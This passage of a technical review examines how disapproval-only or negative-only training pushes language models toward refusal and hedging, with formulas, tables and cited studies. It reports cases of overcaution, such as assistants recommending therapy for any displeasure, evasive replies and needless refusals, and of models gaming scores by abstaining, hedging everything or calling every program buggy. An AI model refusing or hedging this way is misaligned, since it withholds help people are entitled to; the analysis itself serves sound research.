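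In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether negative-only training still works when a model starts out weak. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps with an algorithm related to GRPO. The benchmarks included MATH500, a sample of MATH problems; SynLogic, which has 35 types of generated logic puzzles; and unfamiliar "operation" problems from KOR-Bench.

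| Model and task | Before training | Wrong answers only | Right answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| Llama, operation problems | 60.4% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 1.5% | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 21.0% |

Penalties did not improve Qwen's score on SynLogic, although the task was clearly learnable. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a penalty eliminates a wrong answer that had a probability of 10%, and the remaining answers share the freed probability in proportion to their own probabilities. A right answer that started at 63% rises to 70%, but one that started at 1.5% rises only to 1.7%, because nearly all of the freed probability goes to other wrong answers. A reward directly raises the probability of a rare right answer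 whenever the model produces it.

One alternative explanation is that Qwen had already seen the maths tests. Given the first 80% of a MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 40.2% of the time. But Wu and colleagues found no such leakage for the operation problems, and penalties still improved Llama's score on them, so memorised tests can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the difference to how often a model can already solve the task, measured by Pass@k. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet penalties helped it there about as much as rewards did, so their categories are a little too neat. Llama's starting score of 32.5% may have been high enough for penalties to work.

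Being capable isn't always enough either. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models and concluded that the original finding held only for certain models. Negative-only training improved Qwen2.5-7B-Math, though less than training on both signals. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. The third model, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, scored highest of the three after ordinary reinforcement learning but got worse when trained with only penalties or only rewards.

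The disagreement may come partly from the length of training. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps with no KL penalty, and Zhu and colleagues had already reported a decline after hundreds of updates. Cheng predicts that models with more "negative knowledge" will give shorter, denser answers, but in the newer study penalties made answers longer and rewards made them shorter. This is only indirect evidence against Cheng's prediction, which is about differences in capability between models.

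Anchoring a model with a KL penalty can prevent collapse when the model never succeeds, but it can't supply an ability the model lacks. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested methods on a task that involves finding a path through a graph, and all of them failed when the model had no successes to learn from. With a weak KL penalty, one method made such large negative updates that the model ended up repeating a single character. Starting with a penalty 100 times as strong kept training stable, but the model still never solved the task. The same method solved an easier version of the task, where the model failed less often to begin with.

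*NGRPO* (2025) reports a similar dilemma with fixed penalties in mathematics. A larger penalty could easily make training collapse, with a surge in wrong answers, while a smaller one discouraged the model from exploring alternatives.

A collapse can also look like caution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes a coding model that almost never passed its tests. Within 30 steps, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its output shrank from multi-line edits to about four tokens. The account interprets this as the model settling on a short, safe output that at least didn't make the code worse. The training was designed to reward success too, but the model succeeded so rarely that it had little except failures to learn from.

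### What mathematics has that medicine lacks

In all the successful experiments, the model could already produce good answers often enough that they remained after training with penalties. The Nairobi clinicians rarely disapproved of a response, so a medical model may well meet this condition for routine questions. It is less likely to do so for the unusual cases where expert advice matters most, and a developer can't tell from a disapproval-only dataset which questions meet the condition. To find out, the developer would need to sample many answers to each question and have experts look for good ones, as Pass@k does automatically for mathematics.

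Cost is another obstacle. A single pass through 7,500 problems, with eight answers to each, requires 60,000 judgements. A program can make them almost for free, but experts would need 18,000 hours if each judgement took 18 minutes, as it did in the study of hospital notes. A medical developer would be tempted to reuse old complaints instead, which brings back the risk of squeezing.

Medical judges also approve some bad answers and reject some good ones, while a maths checker rarely does either. The medical judges' rejections may still be more reliable than their approvals, since one visible flaw is enough to reject an answer. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses roughly this kind of setting. It borrows from NPO to make answers with trusted rejections less likely without moving the model far from its original behaviour. Reliable rejections would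 remove one source of error, but the probability taken from rejected answers would still move to other answers.

Most importantly, the maths experiments penalised refusals, because "I can't help with this problem" is a wrong answer to a maths question. No experiment described here tested negative-only training on medical or legal questions with judges who look only for errors, so applying the maths results to those fields is an inference. If judges never mark a refusal as bad, penalties on specific answers can keep making refusals more likely. Judges who also marked needless refusals as bad would come closer to the conditions under which penalties have worked.

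## Why refusal becomes the best-scoring answer

A judge who looks only for errors finds nothing to object to in a refusal. If training counts objections and nothing else, "I can't give medical advice" gets the best possible score on every question, including questions the model could have answered well. How far a model moves towards refusing depends on how strongly training optimizes for that score and on whether anything rewards a good answer.

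### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a disapproval scores −1 and everything else scores 0. An answer that judges disapprove of with probability $q$ then scores $-q$ on average. In the warfarin example, the correct answer (A) scores −0.10, the expert answer (E) −0.05 and the hedge (C) −0.02, while the refusal (D) scores 0. Nothing can score above 0, so even a perfect answer could only tie with the refusal.

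Now suppose judges also give a reward of $a$ for each acceptable answer, while a refusal still scores 0. An answer's average score becomes $a(1-q)-q$, which is positive only when

$$q<\frac{a}{1+a}$$

If an approval counts as much as a disapproval ($a=1$), answering scores better than refusing whenever the chance of disapproval is below 50%. If an approval counts a tenth as much, that limit drops to 9%. The expert answer still scores better than refusing, but the correct answer, with a 10% chance of disapproval, scores slightly worse.

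The threshold is a version of Chow's rule, a 1970 result on when to answer and when to abstain. Recent experiments mostly fix the reward for a right answer at 1 and vary the penalty for a wrong one, $\lambda$. This is the same trade-off with $\lambda=1/a$, and answering scores better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) also derives. Disapproval-only training is the extreme case in which $\lambda$ is infinite, so the model would have to be certain of approval to break even.

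Models respond to these payoffs. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model on logic puzzles, with "I don't know" scoring 0. With penalties from 1 to 5 for wrong answers, it abstained on about 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, and answered wrongly less than 2% of the time. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything and didn't recover. On multiple-choice medical questions, penalties also led to fewer errors but fewer answers.

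Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ran a similar test on grade-school maths problems in *Honesty Is a Race*. Their model got about 70% of its answers right before training, which puts the break-even penalty at 2.3. At a quarter of the break-even penalty, it abstained on 1–3% of new problems. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering those problems would still have scored better than abstaining, so the model hadn't weighed each question separately. Its accuracy had been improving, but had reached only 77–80%, short of the 90% needed for answering to score better overall. The model stopped answering the training problems between steps 40 and 80.

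At a penalty slightly above break-even, by contrast, the model kept answering 94% of the problems. Its accuracy passed the 75% it needed within 40 steps, before it had given up answering. Training can therefore keep a model from learning to refuse if its answers improve quickly enough and right answers earn something. Under disapproval alone, no level of accuracy makes answering score higher than refusing.

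Excessive refusal results from particular scoring rules, and training with different ones can leave a model far too willing to answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable problems gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can't score worse than "I don't know". When Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models the option to abstain and told them they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time.

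### How the KL penalty delays refusal

If training only maximised the score, the model in the five-response example would end up always refusing. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that maximising reward without a KL penalty makes a model's output collapse in this way. With the penalty, training resembles updating a belief, where the starting model is the prior and the rewards are evidence that shifts it without erasing it.

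For disapproval alone, the exact solution from the start of the report becomes

$$\pi_{\star}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-q(y)/\beta}$$

where $q(y)$ is the response's disapproval rate. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, for example, the correct answer's starting probability of 0.25 gets multiplied by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the refusal's 0.15 by 1, before rescaling.

| | Start | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.02$ |
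|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, specific and correct | 25% | 27% | 19% | 0.7% |
| B, recommends naproxen | 30% | 20% | 0.2% | below 0.1% |
| C, hedged | 25% | 29% | 43% | 37% |
| D, refusal | 15% | 18% | 31% | 61% |
| E, excellent expert answer | 5% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Overall disapproval rate | 21% | 15% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Entropy of a label (bits) | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

As $\beta$ falls, a response gains probability only while its own disapproval rate is below the overall rate. The correct answer has a disapproval rate of 10%, so it gains at first, when the overall rate is 21%. By the time $\beta$ reaches about 0.4, the naproxen answer has become so rare that the overall rate is also 10%, and from then on the correct answer loses probability. The expert answer starts to lose probability when the overall rate reaches 5%, and the hedge when it reaches 2%, while the refusal keeps gaining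 throughout.

Reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.02 makes the model much less useful and hardly any safer. The naproxen answer has already nearly disappeared at 0.1, so the further reduction mostly removes the two best answers, whose combined share falls from 26% to 2%. A developer who watched only the disapproval rate would see it fall from 3.2% to 0.9% and might think the model had improved.

Refusal becomes the best-scoring answer because judges sometimes object to acceptable answers. If they objected only to the naproxen answer, the other four responses would all score 0 and keep their relative proportions. The correct answer would settle at 36% and the refusal at 21%, however small $\beta$ became. More careful judging would therefore reduce the pull towards refusal, but even a very low rate of mistaken disapproval matters if $\beta$ is lower still.

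Real training can also produce less varied outputs than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a reward only separates valid outputs from invalid ones and $\beta$ is small, a model that can't reproduce the ideal mixture of valid outputs will tend to concentrate on very few of them. This is a qualitative prediction, not a measurement. Such a model seems likely to settle on a stock refusal, since the same sentence fits every question.

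A low starting probability can also keep a model from learning to refuse. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) had to add refusals to the training data because its models never refused before training. Refusing scored better (0) than a wrong answer (−1), but the models would have needed far too many attempts to discover this. If refusal in the warfarin example started at one in a million, it would reach only about one in 100,000 at a $\beta$ of 0.02, and the hedge would become the most common answer instead. Most chatbots have already had some safety training, though, so they are unlikely to need added refusals.

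### The assistant that recommended therapy

The closest documented case comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, which then became part of the conversation. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons for training the reward models.

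Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had emphasized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. They plotted the assistant's scores against those of the replies in the human data. Its harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of that range, while its helpfulness scores were within the normal range.

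Their explanation is close to the payoff argument. A model can probably score very well on a hostile prompt just by replying "I can't answer that". It only has to recognise which requests are harmful, which is easier to learn than being helpful. More data of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem, because if a refusal counts as the least harmful reply, there is little left to improve.

The researchers would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", a model that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps tried to talk the person out of it. But because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, the data contained hardly any examples of a good reply turning a conversation around. They wrote that the dataset "only tells models what *not* to do". Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem, and the researchers planned to have workers choose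 the best reply in future.

This evidence differs from disapproval-only training because the data were comparisons. Every judgement identified a less harmful reply, even if neither reply was good, while a disapproval label doesn't identify a better reply at all. The explanation is also the researchers' own diagnosis of something they noticed during development. They didn't train two otherwise identical assistants, one on "more harmful" choices and one on "best reply" choices, so they can't say how much of the caution came from asking which reply was more harmful instead of which was best.

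The researchers did run a controlled test of one step in the argument. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share that concerned harmlessness. The models trained only on harmlessness did significantly worse than chance at predicting which reply people found more helpful, which means they had learned to prefer the less helpful one. The KL penalty, with a strength of 0.001, offered little protection against such a preference, and the researchers thought it might have been unnecessary.

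Later that year, many of the same people reported in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) that the earlier assistant could respond to an objectionable question by giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They mainly blame the fact that workers judged harmlessness without regard to evasiveness, so evasive replies won. They mention asking workers to choose the more harmful reply only as a possible further cause. Asking for the better reply instead won't help if judges still think that the better reply is a refusal.

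For the new study, the researchers told the workers who compared finished models to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under this instruction, the harmlessness ratings of an assistant trained on the old data fell during the later stages of training. The researchers suspect that the assistant was becoming more evasive, which the old standard would have rewarded. They had also switched to different workers, so the instruction may not explain the whole change.

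Their new assistant learned from written principles instead of human labels for harm. The researchers had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies, trained on the rewrites, and then used a model's judgements for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", but several things changed at once, including the addition of better replies to imitate, so the study doesn't show which change made it less evasive. Even with the richer signal, too much training produced a new stock response that scored well everywhere, in which the assistant told people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

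OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes unwanted behaviour partly to underspecified instructions for the people who labelled the data, and mentions that a model may refuse innocuous requests or hedge excessively. An early version of GPT-4 declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that they were harmful. The report discusses the instructions only briefly and gives no experiment, but its explanation fits the account in *Constitutional AI*. If nobody tells labellers how to weigh a needless refusal, they may well treat it as the safe choice.

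### Why refusing hides its own cost

A model that refuses also stops producing the answers that could show it was wrong to refuse. Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting, after an imaginary worker in a packaging plant who has to learn to spot bad apples by sight. In *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), the worker finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) analysed learners that get feedback only when they accept an item. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) points out that spam filters face the same problem, because people rarely check the messages that a filter has hidden.

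This one-sided feedback hurts a cautious learner more than a bold one. Suppose there are endless varieties of apple, only one is good, and the worker doesn't know which. With full feedback, the worker can reject everything until told that a rejected apple was good, and will make no mistakes after that. With one-sided feedback, nobody tells them when they reject a good apple, so they have to keep tasting apples they expect to be bad. Raman and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes in the worst case then grows with the square root of the number of apples, so four times as many apples means about twice as many mistakes.

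If only one variety is bad, the worker can taste everything until they find it, making at most one mistake even with one-sided feedback. Similarly, a medical model that starts by answering freely can learn something to avoid from each disapproval. A model that starts by refusing can't discover which questions were safe to answer.

Disapproval-only training is worse than apple tasting in one respect. A worker who throws away a good apple loses something, even without learning that the apple was good, and so has a reason to taste a few doubtful ones. In disapproval-only training, a needless refusal gets the same perfect score as a justified one, so the model has no information about the good answers it withheld and no incentive to look for them.

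Chance makes this worse through the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and never sat on a stove again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, show that a learner that repeats what has worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. The learner stops collecting evidence about those options, which can look like a dislike of risk.

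Suppose a developer collects ten labels on each of 100 answers, all correct and all with a true disapproval rate of 10%. By chance, about seven answers will get three or more disapprovals, so their measured rate will be at least three times the true one. About 35 will get none and look better than they are. Training makes the seven rarer, so judges seldom see them again and their disapproval rate stays overestimated. The error on the 35 gets corrected, because training makes those answers more common and judges label them again.

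A model can come to underestimate an answer's value without abandoning that answer completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that the bias remains when a learner keeps trying a seemingly worse option but does so less often. Most learners that update their beliefs by the rules of probability also come to underestimate an option's value.

In the warfarin example, labels quickly become less informative when judges label the current model's responses. At a $\beta$ of 0.02, a label carries 0.07 bits, down from 0.75 at the start. Getting ten new labels on the correct answer takes about 40 responses at the start but nearly 1,500 by the end. As the model grows more cautious, each new round of labels is therefore less able to correct that caution.

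### What can break the loop

The most direct remedy is to let judges disapprove of needless refusals, which still requires only a yes-or-no label. Suppose judges disapprove of half the refusals to the warfarin question. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the probability of the refusal falls from 31% to 0.3%, but most of that probability moves to the hedge, which rises to 62%. If judges also disapprove of 30% of the hedges, the correct answer rises to 67% and the expert answer to 22%. Training harder now helps. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.02 raises the expert answer to 71% because it now has the lowest disapproval rate.

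Rewarding acceptable answers isn't enough if the hedge counts as acceptable. With $a=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the refusal almost disappears, but the hedge reaches 76%. Judges have to require more of a vague answer than that it contains no errors.

Penalising refusals needs care where refusing is sometimes right. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) penalised its model for refusing harmless requests. When this penalty had about the same weight as safety, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the paper gave safety much more weight. The penalty also depended on knowing which requests were harmless, which in medicine an expert would often have to decide.

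Forced exploration supplies the missing evidence. The apple-tasting algorithm in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) tastes a random selection of the apples that the learner would have skipped. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that a learner can follow a fixed rule instead and still succeed whenever the problem is learnable at all. The developer of a medical model could similarly require it to attempt a share of the questions it would otherwise refuse, and show the attempts to judges instead of patients.

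Exploration can correct an estimate that scores an answer too low, but it doesn't change the rewards. If judges really disapprove of the correct answer 10% of the time, it will still score worse than a refusal, however many labels are collected. Exploration is therefore useful mainly alongside a penalty for needless refusals or a reward for good answers.

Mixing in helpfulness data changes the incentives without anyone labelling refusals. It partly fixed the problem in Anthropic's case, and a small experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov shows why it matters. They trained a coding model to decide whether programs contained bugs, and rewarded it for proving that a buggy program failed. When they trained it only on buggy programs, it learned within 30 steps to call every program buggy, although it had recognised 80% of correct programs before. When they added correct programs and kept the same rewards,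 it recognised 97% of them after 100 steps, but it caught far fewer bugs. They ran each version only once, and calling a program buggy is only an analogy for refusal.

The helpfulness data also have to cover the right subjects. Bai and colleagues suggest that their reward models may have first classified each conversation by type, then scored each type by a different standard. Helpfulness data on cooking and travel might therefore do little to prevent refusals to answer questions about warfarin.

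## Why models hedge

A model that has stopped refusing can still avoid most disapproval by saying very little. In the warfarin example, when judges disapproved of half the refusals but checked the other answers only for errors, the hedge (C) became by far the most common response.

Hedging includes caveats, vague wording and referrals to someone else. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that concepts have vague boundaries and that hedges make statements fuzzier or less fuzzy. Later researchers added that hedges let speakers show how committed they are to a statement. A judge looking for errors will find less to object to when the speaker commits to less.

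### Fewer claims, fewer objections

Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of flagging an error in each checkable claim, independently of the others, and disapproves of any answer with at least one flag. An answer with $n$ claims then draws disapproval with probability

$$1-0.95^n$$

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is 10% for two claims, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. The longer answer does worse even though each of its claims is just as reliable.

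Errors tend to occur together. A model that misreads the question may get five claims wrong at once, so the gap between short and long answers is smaller than the formula implies.

Vague wording also lowers the 5% itself. "Naproxen is safe with warfarin" is false, but hardly anyone could object to "some painkillers may not suit everyone". Adding a sentence that refers the reader to a doctor carries almost no risk.

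The warfarin example assumes that judges disapprove of the expert answer (E) 5% of the time, which is lower than this calculation would give. The correct answer (A) makes three claims and draws disapproval 10% of the time, while E makes about six claims. If judges flagged E's claims as often as they flag A's, they would disapprove of E 19% of the time, and at a $\beta$ of 0.1 its probability would end up below 2% instead of at 6%.

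### When a hedge is informative

A hedge helps the reader if it appears where the model is likely to be wrong. Calibration formalizes this idea. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Consider three models that each answer the same 100 drug questions and get 86 right. One never hedges, one hedges on the 20 answers it is least sure of, and one hedges on everything. Suppose judges disapprove of 80% of unhedged errors and 20% of hedged errors, and never disapprove of a right answer.

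| Model | Errors stated plainly | Hedged errors | Expected disapprovals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 14 | 0 | 11.2 |
| Hedges on 20 doubtful answers | 4 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Hedges on all 100 | 0 | 14 | 2.8 |

A patient using the second model could ask a pharmacist about the 20 hedged answers and catch 10 of the 14 errors. The third model's hedges don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, so the patient would have to check about 71 answers to catch as many. But the third model gets the fewest disapprovals, because hedging a wrong answer makes disapproval less likely and hedging a right one doesn't make it more likely.

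Judges could discourage needless hedging by disapproving of it, but they would have to decide whether each hedged claim was well established, which takes more work than looking for errors. They also see one answer at a time, and calibration is a pattern across many answers.

Misplaced hedges may also do harm. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how hedges affected people working with an AI partner. When the researchers put hedges on exactly the partner's wrong turns, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns barely changed. In another version, the system hedged based on its own uncertainty estimate, and 69% of the hedges fell on real errors. Acceptance of the correct turns it hedged by mistake dropped from 87% to 49%. The overall effects in this version weren't statistically significant, so the size of that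 drop is uncertain.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models create the opposite incentive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making confident false statements partly because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Most of these tests, like ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable problems, give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. They also give no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail.

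Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below an answer with some invented details.

Their remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, since Chow's rule depends on it. For example, if the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the threshold is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9.

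*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested the idea on 4,326 factual questions with four models that were among the best in late 2025. The researchers added a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

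When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested how such incentives affect training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a reader to combine facts from two paragraphs. To make some questions uncertain, the researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. One version of the model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another also had to state its confidence $q$, from 0 to 1, and received

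$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. A model that is right 80% of the time loses 0.16 on average if it states 80% confidence, 0.20 if it states 100% and 0.80 if it states 0%.

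Training with only disapproval removes the first term of this penalty, because the model isn't penalized for giving a right answer with too little confidence. The remaining term, $(1-p)q^2$, is lowest at zero confidence, however likely the answer is to be right. A model trained only on objections to errors therefore has no incentive to save its hedges for doubtful answers.

The point for a right answer is needed because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the point added, an honest model with probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p^2$, so it always does better with an answer that is more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues show that adding the point works for scoring rules with a limited penalty but can fail for the logarithmic rule, whose penalty has no limit. Under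 that rule, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19, while a deliberate error with 0% confidence would score 0.

The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error. To calculate this error, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
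|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward worsened calibration on unfamiliar tests but improved it on HotpotQA. The trained model's accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 1 in both settings, which suggests that it stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration improved on HotpotQA because more of its answers were right, but its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

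The Brier term reversed most of the damage to calibration with little loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Prompting the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of a correctness reward and a Brier score.

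An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the method requires data on which answers are right. Doctors could provide that data for medical answers, but they would have to mark the right ones as well as the wrong ones.

### Hedges in medical tests

OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on realistic health conversations and scores their answers against criteria written by physicians. The aims stated in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* include "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence" and recognising when more context is needed.

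*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) shows how criteria like these treat a missing hedge. In one example, a user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. An answer loses 10 points for stating that the tea works as well as other antidepressants. It gains 8 for explaining that the tea isn't a sufficient treatment by itself, and 7 for discussing the trial evidence while preserving the uncertainty. On these three criteria, the model scored −10 before training on such rubrics and 15 afterwards. A refusal would have scored 0, more than the overconfident answer but less than the informative hedge.

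Unnecessary hedges can lose marks too. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), which draws on HealthBench's theme of responding under uncertainty, gives 2 out of 5 to an answer that includes "please consult a doctor" without addressing the specific uncertainty. An answer earns a 4 if its confidence is in proportion to the evidence, and a 5 if it also explains where the uncertainty comes from and, where relevant, suggests a way to reduce it.

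LLM Reference lists GPT-5.6 Sol's July 2026 score of 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinical work, as the highest of the three models it tracks. According to the site, Anthropic's HealthBench results aren't comparable because they use a different scoring method. The score is adjusted for length, which should discourage padding answers with caveats. But it combines many qualities, so it doesn't measure whether a model hedges too much or too little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this newer model is less likely to add excessive caveats to sensitive requests in general.

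Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, tested whether models can express partial support for a cancer treatment. They created 500 fictional lung cancer cases, each with a recommended therapy, and had models label the therapy "Supported", "Partially Supported", "Unsupported" or "Insufficient Information". In the 60 "Partially Supported" cases, the drug suited the tumour, but an oncologist needed to review the plan because, for example, the patient was very ill or had already had many treatments.

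Ashrafi and colleagues tried eight combinations of model and prompt, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each missed 83% to 100% of those 60 cases, even though the prompts defined the label. The errors went in both directions, with the most accurate combination calling 31 of the therapies "Supported" and 29 "Unsupported". The researchers call this over-refusal, but the models didn't refuse to answer, and the result is better evidence that they couldn't express partial support than that they were too cautious. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

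Specialists could use the category more reliably. Two oncologists reviewed ten of the "Partially Supported" cases. One agreed with the label on all ten, and the other agreed on eight.

The study's Safety Score also shows how one-sided scoring can hide the problem. The score heavily penalises endorsing a bad therapy, but a system that called every therapy "Unsupported" would get full marks for "catching" the partially supported ones. That system would earn at least 80 points out of 100 under the score's formula, more than the 76.4 that GPT-4o earned with a basic prompt.

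### Evidence that models hedge too little

At least one kind of caveat, the medical disclaimer, has nearly disappeared from models' answers to medical questions. If disapproval pushed all medical models towards hedging, we would expect caveats to become more common. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

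The study counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. It deliberately excluded advice to see a doctor, which is the hedge in the warfarin example, so a model could have dropped its disclaimers and still referred every patient to a doctor. The 2022 figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose disclaimer rate ranged from 80.7% on mental health questions to 0.3% on drug safety and interactions. On questions like the warfarin one, the rate was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

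The results for medical images are less clear. Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But they also report rates between 26% and 69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on the type of image, which would put the average of the four 2025 models at about 10%. Models that diagnosed images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers, and models added more disclaimers to high-risk images than to low-risk ones. The cause of the decline is unknown because developers don't publish the relevant details of their training.

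A model can use fewer disclaimers without giving readers less information about its uncertainty. "I am not a doctor" applies equally to a model's best and worst answers, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to check. Sharma and colleagues are more concerned that patients will mistake fluent answers for professional advice, and recommend disclaimers that adapt to how serious the question is.

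Other studies find that models also leave out informative hedges. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that models' most common error on clinical text was removing signs of uncertainty, such as the "possible" in "possible pneumonia". The models recognised uncertainty moderately well when asked about it directly. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a "humility deficit" in answers to medical questions, which remained under varied instructions. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), earlier research found that models prioritised decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and that their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations.

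None of these studies isolated disapproval-only training. Commercial models also learn from comparisons, demonstrations and automatic checks, any of which could outweigh a pressure to hedge.

### How competing rewards can cancel the pressure

Human preferences may counteract the pressure to hedge. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. The paper takes this finding from earlier work and does not test it, so it is weaker evidence than a direct experiment with raters.

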